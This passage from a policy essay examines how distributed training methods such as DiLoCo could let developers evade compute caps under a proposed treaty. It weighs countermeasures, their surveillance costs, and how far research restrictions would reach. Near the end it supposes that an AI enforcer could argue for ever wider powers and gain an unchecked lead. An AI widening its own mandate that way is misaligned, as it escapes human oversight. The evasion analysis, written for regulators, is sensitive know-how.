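But the copies drift apart between exchanges, and the average of two good copies may be worse than either. In the 2023 experiments, however, perplexity rose by only 2.9 per cent when sites exchanged updates every 1,000 steps instead of every 50.

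DiLoCo also undermines the proposed limit on traffic between groups of chips. Under such a limit, training a model with 100 billion parameters would require 230 days of exchanges, but DiLoCo would cut this to about 11 hours if the groups exchanged data only once every 500 steps.

### The published record

The first DiLoCo models were tiny, with 60 to 400 million parameters. In the main test, eight copies of a 150-million-parameter model reached a perplexity of 15.02 (a loss of 2.71), compared with 15.30 (a loss of 2.73) for ordinary training with the same data and compute. Ordinary training reached a lower perplexity, 14.72, when it ran for eight times as many steps, but this took eight times as long.

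To find out whether the method would still work for larger models, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, trained models of nine sizes with different numbers of copies. They tuned the settings separately for the seven smaller sizes, then used the resulting trends to choose settings for the two largest. Some of their losses were:

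| Parameters | Ordinary training | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | 3.508 | 3.554 | 3.621 |
| 550 million | 2.653 | 2.657 | 2.673 | 2.698 |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | 2.323 | 2.332 | 2.351 |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | 2.086 | 2.096 | not tested |

The penalty grows with the number of copies and shrinks as the model gets larger. With eight copies, the loss was 3.9 per cent higher than in ordinary training for the smallest model but only 1.1 per cent higher at 2.4 billion parameters. With two copies, the larger models did slightly better than under ordinary training. Because loss falls so slowly with compute, a developer would need about 24 per cent more compute to make up for even a 1.1 per cent increase, under the scaling law by Kaplan and colleagues.

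Start-ups have trained larger models over the public internet. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) describes the first 10-billion-parameter model trained by contributors around the world. The largest such run so far is Covenant-72B, which anyone with suitable hardware could join without permission. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) compares the model with others trained over the internet and with two trained in ordinary data centres. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25 per cent. The compute figures come from the formula 6ND.

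| Model | Where trained | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² FLOP | 32.7% |
| Consilience | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 67.1% |
| K2 | Data centre | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP | 65.5% |
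| Llama 2 70B | Data centre | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B did about as well as the two data-centre models on MMLU but somewhat worse on several other tests, including one of common-sense reasoning. The comparison is not controlled, since the developers used different data, and Llama 2 dates from 2023. The result shows that training over the internet need not severely reduce quality at this scale, but it doesn't show that such training can match the frontier. The contributors' chips spent 94.5 per cent of their time computing, against about 82 per cent for INTELLECT-1, even though Covenant-72B was seven times as large.

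The compute column matters more to an enforcer than the scores. Training Covenant-72B used nearly half the compute allowed by MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, and almost 50 times the amount above which the draft treaty would require approval.

The original method also made every site wait for the slowest. In Google's latest version, Decoupled DiLoCo, a coordinator collects updates from whichever sites are ready and gives more weight to those that have processed more data. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, found that it matched ordinary training on benchmarks for models of up to 9 billion parameters. They also simulated 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year. The chips spent 88 per cent of their time on useful work when divided into eight independent groups, compared with 58 per cent when they all had to stay synchronised.

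*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States. In the company's tests, models trained this way averaged 64.1 per cent on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4 per cent for ordinary training.

Google designed this resilience for broken hardware, but it would also help a training run survive enforcement. If inspectors shut down one of eight equal sites, the other seven continue from nearly the same point, and each has a full copy of the model. To stop the run, the enforcer would have to shut down all the sites at about the same time or find the coordinator.

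### A few large data centres

How distributed training affects a cap depends on the size of the sites. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish companies that link their own data centres from communities whose members pool their computers with nobody in charge. Both use much the same methods, but companies mainly want to get around electricity shortages.

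Google has already split the training of Gemini 2.5 among several nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a company might train one model on 10 gigawatts of power, about as much as all the Nvidia AI chips in the world could draw at the end of 2024. Its hypothetical network joins 23 sites in the eastern United States with 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre-optic cable. The cable and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres. The connections would be fast enough for the sites to exchange updates after every batch, so they wouldn't need DiLoCo.

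Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single campuses where they can get enough power. A network of sites has more points of failure, needs permits from many local authorities, and would be little use if a future training method needed more communication between them.

An enforcer could easily find the sites in Epoch AI's example, because even the smallest would draw 300 megawatts, more than 40 times as much as a cluster of 10,000 H100s. But the enforcer also has to know which sites are training the same model. If it applied the cap to each site separately, 23 equal sites could together train a model with 23 times the permitted compute.

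### Many small clusters

A cap is harder to enforce when a training run is spread over clusters that are each too small to require registration. Under MIRI's draft treaty, those are clusters with no more computing power than 16 H100s.

Public volunteer networks work in roughly this way, but they are not secret. Covenant-72B recruited at least 70 strangers over the whole run and tracked them on a public blockchain. An inspector could have joined. All the contributors exchanged updates through one company's storage service, so a government could probably have halted the run by contacting that company. Kryś and colleagues worry about future networks with no such central point, where nobody would be accountable and there would be no obvious way to stop the run. When they wrote in 2025, no training network was fully decentralised.

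Epoch AI found that the computing power used in the largest internet training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020. Frontier runs were growing about fivefold a year, from a starting point roughly 1,000 times higher. If both trends continued, the internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

Epoch AI doubts that they will continue, because volunteers and small companies own too few chips. It compares the projects with Folding@home, a volunteer network that simulates proteins, which at its peak could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. A network with as much money behind it as Bitcoin's could perform about 3 × 10²⁷. From these comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that internet runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger than those of 2025, and that the current growth could last three to six years. Three to six years looks too long, because at 20-fold growth a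 year, even a 5,000-fold increase takes less than three years.

Overall, Epoch AI expects training over the internet to be technically feasible at frontier scale but unlikely to catch up with the frontier this decade. That is reassuring for a government that only wants to regulate the frontier. It is much less reassuring if the protective cap is set at an absolute level, because a run on the scale of Folding@home would use 20 times the compute MIRI's cap allows, however far ahead the frontier was by then.

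A single developer who owned all the small clusters would not need to recruit in public. Rahman (2026) simulated this case in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* and concluded that a well-funded developer could exceed proposed compute thresholds using only unregistered clusters, at costs that rise steeply with scale. Rahman works at MIRI, so the finding is partly a criticism of the institute's own draft treaty. The result depends on extrapolating published experiments to much larger runs, although Rahman mostly assumed that the methods would perform worse at untested sizes.

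Post-training is easier to spread across sites than pre-training, because sites can generate a model's attempts at problems without constantly exchanging updates. The start-up Prime Intellect used more than 800 groups of machines to generate attempts for INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. Kryś and colleagues note that INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse in outside tests than the model it started from, perhaps for reasons unrelated to distributed training. If later efforts go better, MIRI's separate limit on post-training will be harder to enforce than its main cap.

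### What still limits small sites

Memory is one obstacle, because in DiLoCo every site has to hold the whole model. Training takes much more memory than inference, since the chips must store adjustments and running averages as well as the parameters. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters takes about 1.6 terabytes to train but only 200 gigabytes to run.

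The memory a developer needs also grows with the size of the run. Developers get the most from their compute with roughly 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio that Charles and colleagues used. Putting D = 20N into the formula C ≈ 6ND gives

N ≈ √(C ÷ 120)

The best model for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP therefore has about 91 billion parameters, and the best one for 10²⁶ FLOP has about 910 billion. A developer whose sites can't hold a model of that size can either train a smaller one on more data, which wastes much of the compute, or split the model between sites. Pluralis Research has trained split models of about 8 billion parameters, but splitting requires the sites to exchange intermediate results much more often.

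Adding sites also brings diminishing returns. In the 2023 experiments, going from eight copies to 64 took eight times the compute and lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96. Epoch AI estimates from the work of Charles and colleagues that going from one copy to eight wastes enough compute that a developer needs 1.5 times as much for the same result. If every further eightfold increase costs the same again, M copies need

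1.5^(log₈ M)

times as much compute as one. That is 2.25 times for 64 copies and about six times for 10,000. Charles and colleagues tested no more than eight copies, so the larger figures are guesses. They may be too high for very large models, which lose less from averaging.

Distributed training also doesn't reduce the number of chips a developer needs. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours wherever the chips are, and more once the losses from extra copies of the model are included. The world had the equivalent of about 15.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and less than 2 per cent of them were in the largest data centre. There are easily enough chips for a very large distributed run, but most already have owners who are using them or renting them out. Someone who bought a large share would probably attract attention.

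Using more sites also makes the enforcer more likely to find at least one. If it has an independent 1 per cent chance of finding each site during the run, its chance of finding at least one is 63 per cent with 100 sites and 99 per cent with 500. But Rahman warns that a regulator who finds a site may not be able to prove that it belongs to a larger run. The enforcer would then have to trace the other sites before the run finished.

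### Countermeasures and the surveillance they need

Rahman recommends registering clusters that exceed a memory limit, even if they are too slow to exceed the limit on computing power. Barnett thinks this might be enough. The rule relies on the strongest technical obstacle to training across many sites, and an inspector can check a machine's memory without reading anyone's data.

However, running large models also takes a lot of memory. A trillion-parameter model needs about a terabyte to run, which is more than a 50-billion-parameter model needs for training. A limit low enough to prevent training the smaller model would also mean registering every hospital, university or law firm that runs the larger one on its own machines, often to keep its data private.

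If a memory limit isn't enough, Barnett suggests lowering the size at which clusters must register. Each reduction would require many more owners to register. A hundred thousand chips make up 6,250 clusters of 16, or 25,000 of four. False alarms increase in proportion, so an enforcer watching ten times as many clusters will wrongly flag ten times as many. At lower thresholds, the enforcer would be inspecting university departments and small companies, and eventually people's homes.

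Chip tracking could show that many small clusters belonged to one buyer, if the register also named the person who ultimately controlled each company listed. An enforcer would then have records of where even small numbers of chips were and who owned them, including chips owned by people with no interest in training models.

Rahman also recommends forensic accounting, since anyone assembling thousands of chips has to pay for, house and power them. Banks already look for customers who split a large deposit into small ones to avoid a reporting rule, and Kryś and colleagues call the equivalent in AI "compute structuring". An investigator with a court order could examine one suspect's accounts. But to find an unknown developer, the enforcer would need to search payments across the economy and match them with chip sales and electricity bills. An AI could do this quickly, but governments would have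 to give it routine access to financial records that they normally protect even from one another.

Barnett mentions asking internet providers to look for patterns of data transfer that suggest distributed training, though competent adversaries might defeat this. Sites that exchange less data produce less distinctive traffic, so providers would have to watch more customers more closely. Intelligence agencies could also look for secret runs directly. Barnett would also restrict research on distributed training, but the methods described here are already public.

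Relying on whistleblowers would require the least new infrastructure. A developer with hundreds of sites needs people to buy, install and repair the hardware, and a reward or a promise of protection might persuade one of them to come forward. This still widens surveillance somewhat, because it encourages employees to report on one another, and an enforcer that must catch every run would have to investigate even weak or malicious tips. Whistleblowing may also become less reliable as AI systems take over managing clusters, because fewer people will know what the chips are doing.

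## How much AI research would stay free

A compute cap is appealing because it stops a few enormous training runs and leaves other AI research alone. How much research stays free depends on where the cap is set and on what restrictions the enforcer has to add later to keep it effective.

### Who each cap would affect

The price of a training run is a rough guide to who could afford to break a cap. At $2 per H100-hour and 40 per cent of peak speed, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million. Developers spend several times more on the experiments that precede the final run. Under MIRI's draft treaty, monitoring starts at a hundredth of the cap, and the table applies the same ratio to the other three caps.

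| Cap | Price of a run at the cap | Stopped | Monitored | Left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | $140 million | The largest runs of the richest companies | Most other commercial models, large open-weight models | Most start-ups, universities, hobbyists |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | $14 million | Probably most frontier models, the largest open-weight models | Mid-sized open-weight models, start-ups that train their own models | Most universities, hobbyists |
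| 10²⁴ FLOP | $1.4 million | All frontier companies, leading open-weight developers, well-funded start-ups | Smaller start-ups, university groups with runs above $14,000 | Small academic experiments, hobbyists |
| 10²² FLOP | $14,000 | Nearly everyone who trains a useful language model from scratch | Research on a single chip, including some hobbyists | Theory, very small models |

A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would leave nearly all AI research free, but it might not stop every frontier model. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts the training compute of leading models at about 10²⁷ FLOP. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish says most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier.

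A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would start to affect developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B would be legal, since each took about half that much compute to train. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, would exceed the cap. The formula 6ND (six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens) puts its training compute near 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

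MIRI's own cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would forbid all three. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above that cap by mid-2025. The separate post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP, which costs about $140,000 to reach, would affect many start-ups more than the cap would, because they build on other people's models. The coding company Cursor, which used more compute on reinforcement learning than its base model took to pre-train, would almost certainly have exceeded that limit.

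Universities could keep training models under MIRI's cap, but with much less independence. A run above 10²² FLOP, or about $14,000 of computer time, would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The run could use only methods on an approved list, so a group with a new design could not test it at that scale. A university with more than 16 H100s would have to declare them, and might have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely. An AI inspector could shorten the wait for approval, but it could not reduce the number of forbidden methods.

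Volunteer training networks would probably disappear. Covenant-72B, which was trained on one, took less than half the compute MIRI's draft allows under its cap, but the draft treats chips that work together over a network as one cluster. Once a network's total passed 16 H100s, all the volunteers' chips would have to be kept in declared facilities.

A cap of 10²² FLOP would forbid a repeat of GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020 with roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP. If monitoring started at a hundredth of the cap, or 10²⁰ FLOP, it would cover runs that cost as little as $140. A good gaming card has perhaps a sixth of an H100's speed, so a hobbyist training on one continuously would need approval in less than three weeks. The experiments behind the Transformer used 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, so they would not have needed approval.

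### Exceptions for medicine and self-driving vehicles

MIRI's draft relaxes the cap for some specialised uses. The technical body may permit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP for medical technology, self-driving vehicles, safety evaluations and other work it considers safe. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, it may approve runs by default, so that inspectors need a reason to refuse. The draft also encourages research on drug discovery, new materials, climate models and robots for particular tasks.

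Researchers in these fields would have no guaranteed exemption, because either the United States or China could veto an exception. MIRI chose the exceptions with the aim of preventing superintelligence, which a model that steers cars is unlikely to become. A protective AI with a mandate against pandemics would have to guard against different risks. It could safely exempt a model that reads X-rays, but a drug-discovery model may contain a good deal of information about toxins or viruses. The medical exception would have to distinguish between kinds of biological data, and some useful medical research would lose its exemption.

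### A fixed line and the start-ups

A cap that exempts start-ups today may cover them later. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal safety bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. The bill classes models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier systems. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies. But he objected that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). According to EconoTimes, Sacks added on 30 November that large laboratories could absorb the costs of such rules more easily than small firms.

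Many companies could plausibly afford a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP eventually. Such a run costs $14 million now, but if the price of computation fell by 30 per cent a year, it would cost a little over $2 million in five years.

A law that imposes duties can exempt small developers by setting revenue and spending thresholds. The policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June covers a developer above 10²⁵ FLOP only if it also earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the company's head of federal affairs describing its draft bill as a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language. If the bill keeps those thresholds, most start-ups will be exempt for as long as they stay small.

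A protective cap can't use that test, because a small company's model is just as dangerous as a large company's. Sacks's objection is therefore stronger against a cap than against the bill he criticised.

The safety case for lowering the line starts from the same trend. Anthropic notes that the FLOP needed to train dangerous models may fall, and according to The Decoder it wants to review the criteria at least once a year and eventually replace compute thresholds with ones based on capabilities. If leading models do take 10²⁷ FLOP and better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability tenfold a year, a start-up with 10²⁵ FLOP could match today's leading models in two years. Sacks would see an ordinary small company that the law should leave alone, while someone worried about catastrophes would see many more people with a model that was at the frontier two years earlier. Both would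 be right, but they would disagree about the rule because they disagree about how dangerous today's leading models are.

Safety advocates made almost the opposite complaint about the bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the Commerce Department could never set standards for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which must weigh the harm to the developer and its users. These limits are a defect if the danger is growing quickly, but they also keep the enforcer's mandate narrow. An enforcer with the power to keep up with new methods would also have the power to regulate more of the field.

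### How the mandate could widen

Each development that weakens a cap has a natural countermeasure, and each countermeasure takes away a freedom that the original cap left alone.

| Addition to the mandate | Development that would prompt it | Freedom it removes |
|---|---|---|
| A lower cap | Better algorithms make models just below the cap dangerous | Training models that were legal the year before |
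| Registration of smaller clusters | Dangerous training needs fewer chips, or spreads across many small sites | Owning a few AI chips without telling anyone |
| Limits on algorithm research | Efficiency rises faster than the enforcer can lower the cap | Studying, publishing and teaching better ways to train general models |
| Limits on distributed-training research | Small clusters can work together over ordinary connections | Developing training methods for people without a data centre |
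| Surveillance of researchers | Governments have to check that the research limits work | Changing jobs, moving abroad or pursuing an idea in private |
| Monitoring of inference | A dangerous model exists, longer reasoning makes a permitted model dangerous, or AI systems do the forbidden research | Using a model in private |

Registration could reach ordinary computers within a few years. If the compute needed for a dangerous model falls threefold a year, the largest cluster allowed to go unregistered must shrink at the same rate to keep the same protection. It would go from 16 H100s to fewer than two after two years, and to less than one after three. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they consider such monitoring morally undesirable. They propose research restrictions largely to avoid it, because a government that controls the work of some thousands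 of specialists may not need to inspect everyone's computer.

Barnett would also discourage direct sales of AI chips to small buyers well before any cap, and steer those buyers towards renting from cloud companies. They could still do most of their work, but they would need a provider's permission, and the provider could see how much computing power they used.

Monitoring inference could reduce people's privacy and limit which models they can run. Barnett describes two methods. Monitors could look for forbidden work, such as weapons design or AI research, or check that chips run only approved models. Under the second method, people could keep their queries secret, but they could not run a model they had modified until someone approved it. Either method would also have to cover the small clusters that can run a dangerous model.

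The mandate could widen in this way without any change to its stated purpose, because an AI told to prevent dangerous rivals could argue for every row of the table as a means to that end. Its makers would have to list the permitted means as well as the goal, and allow only people to add to the list.

### Why a longer cap leads to research restrictions

In *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, Barnett argues that governments would probably need some restrictions on AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months. Researchers can keep finding ways to train dangerous models below the cap or on unmonitored clusters. This may not take long, because efficiency is rising somewhere between threefold and sixtyfold a year.

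Whether a cap would last only "a few months" depends on its goal. If the goal is to stop AI from improving, the cap starts to fail almost at once, because each new method improves the models trained under it. A protective AI only needs to keep those models from becoming dangerous, and a cap with a hundredfold safety margin would do that for more than a year, even with sixtyfold progress per year.

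Scher and colleagues add two reasons that don't depend on average rates. First, progress sometimes comes in jumps. By one estimate, the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. If an enforcer lowers the cap on a schedule, one such invention could erase most of its margin with little warning. Second, a completely different approach to AI might need so little compute that no cap would matter.

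Their draft therefore restricts research from the start, rather than waiting for the cap to weaken. It covers four kinds of work:

- methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- distributed training that would work outside monitored facilities, or that helps developers evade the thresholds
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

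A division of the technical body would classify each activity as either controlled, meaning that governments monitor it, or banned. Nobody could fund, teach, publish or supervise banned research. The Director-General's 30-day emergency power over the thresholds would also cover the line between controlled and banned research. The draft also requires clusters above 16 H100s to be registered and provides for interviews with researchers. The most detailed plan for a compute cap therefore includes most of the additions in the table from the start, which is strong evidence that a lasting cap cannot stand alone.

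The boundary between free and banned research would be hard to draw. The draft's definition of frontier methods leaves out prompting and other techniques that don't change a model's parameters, but the commentary extends the ban to algorithms for inference. Research on applications is free as long as it doesn't advance general abilities, but researchers can't always predict whether it will. The team that invented the Transformer, for example, was working on machine translation. The draft would have each country set up a secure system for reporting and containing such accidental discoveries. Researchers who made one would have to report it to an official and could not publish it.

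### Checking what researchers do

Scher (2025) defended the research ban as only a little crazy in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given before MIRI finished the draft. Since 1946, the United States has treated some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, and for decades it controlled the export of cryptography. In 2014 it stopped funding some experiments that make viruses more dangerous, but it didn't ban the experiments themselves. Scher presents these as evidence that governments can restrict research, not that doing so is easy or even legal. The main court cases on nuclear secrets and cryptography ended without a Supreme Court ruling, so nobody knows whether the American constitution allows a rule that makes ideas secret by default.

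Each country would have an agency to enforce the ban at home, which would keep in touch with researchers working near the ban's boundary and punish violations. Scher and colleagues think the penalties may need to be severe, and say states could consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. They also want incentives, which could include a programme to support AI researchers who lose their jobs, similar to an international centre that helped keep former Soviet nuclear scientists employed on peaceful work from 1994.

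Countries would also have to check on one another. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted research or now work close to it, and would track where they work. Auditors from both countries would work inside the riskiest organisations, such as former AI laboratories that say they now make only products. Scher compares these auditors to the two government inspectors stationed at every American nuclear power plant.

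How intrusive this becomes depends on how many people it covers. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000 and attendance at the main AI conferences at about 70,000. At least several million people have basic technical knowledge of AI. If officials interviewed each person four times a year, and each official did 400 interviews a year, it would take 50 officials to cover the company staff, 700 to cover the conference attendees, and 100,000 to cover ten million people with basic knowledge.

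The expense of hiring those 100,000 officials would keep human inspectors from watching most people. An AI enforcer could read millions of people's code, papers and messages without needing more staff, so it needs an explicit legal limit on whom it may watch.

Scher calls verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points and isn't sure the methods would work. A small group pursuing a different approach to AI on ordinary computers could be very hard to find. Researchers could also move to countries that refuse to cooperate, as Barnett warns. Scher proposes borrowing the methods governments use to keep soldiers and intelligence officers from defecting, but these would restrict the movement of people who never agreed to work for the state. And if AI systems do most of the research, interviews with humans will reveal little. Inspectors would then have to monitor inference to find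 out what the AIs were working on.

Scher and colleagues answer the charge that all this invites authoritarian rule by arguing that the alternative is worse, since a private company might build a superintelligence controlled by one to ten people. This is a serious argument for a treaty that stops everyone, but a much weaker one for a protective AI, because its owners would control both the most powerful AI in existence and the system for watching researchers.

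### Ways to keep the mandate narrow

A temporary cap may need few of these additions. With a hundredfold safety margin and Epoch AI's central estimate of tenfold yearly progress, a two-year cap might work without any research restrictions, but a five-year cap probably would not. A short cap also gives people less time to build secret clusters or perfect distributed training.

This assumes that the safety margin is real and that nobody makes a discovery like the Transformer in the meantime. At tenfold yearly progress, one more 7.2-fold jump would end the two-year cap about ten months early. The plan also assumes that the cap lasts long enough to prepare for what follows. Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they want one that can last for decades, because nobody knows how long it will take to make advanced AI safe. They consider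 it irresponsible to rely on AI systems to shorten the work by doing the safety research, as some people hope to, because early systems may be unable to solve the problem or may be unsafe themselves. Using AI this way would also require an exception to any ban on AI systems doing AI research.

Under a relative standard, rivals only have to stay weaker than the protective AI, so the cap might rise as that AI improves instead of falling. Suppose its developers start with 10²⁶ FLOP, use four times as much every year, and cap everyone else at a hundredth of what they use. The cap would rise from 10²⁴ to 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in two years, and models the size of DeepSeek-R1 would become legal again. Researchers could publish freely, because the protective AI would benefit from their discoveries too.

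For this to work, the AI's lead has to be useful against every harm in its mandate, but it is of little use against a pathogen that someone makes in secret. People would also have to accept an AI whose lead keeps growing over anything that might correct it. Other researchers' freedom would depend on letting one developer do training runs of any size while everyone else is capped.

Defences against particular catastrophes could replace some limits on AI. If every company that makes DNA to order checked for dangerous sequences, a model that can design a pathogen would be less useful to someone who had no way to make it. Better vaccines would reduce the harm from a successful attack, and secure software would make it harder for a rival to break into power grids or the protective AI itself. If such measures meant that an attacker needed a model trained with ten times as much compute, the cap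 could be ten times as high. Alternatively, the same cap would last a year longer if progress cut the compute needed for a given ability tenfold each year.

Scher and colleagues doubt that this would be enough. They expect AI to produce at least one technology, possibly biological weapons, that is cheap to attack with and too difficult to defend against. Even where defence eventually wins, attackers may have the advantage at first, for instance while engineers are still securing critical computer systems. A superintelligence might also invent weapons that nobody has thought to prepare for.

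The last point matters less for a protective AI whose mandate lists the catastrophes it must prevent, because governments can at least plan a defence against each one. They would still have to set up these defences before the cap failed and keep them working everywhere. A single supplier that shipped DNA without screening it could serve attackers from any country, so screening would need international enforcement too. But that burden would fall on DNA manufacturers rather than AI researchers.
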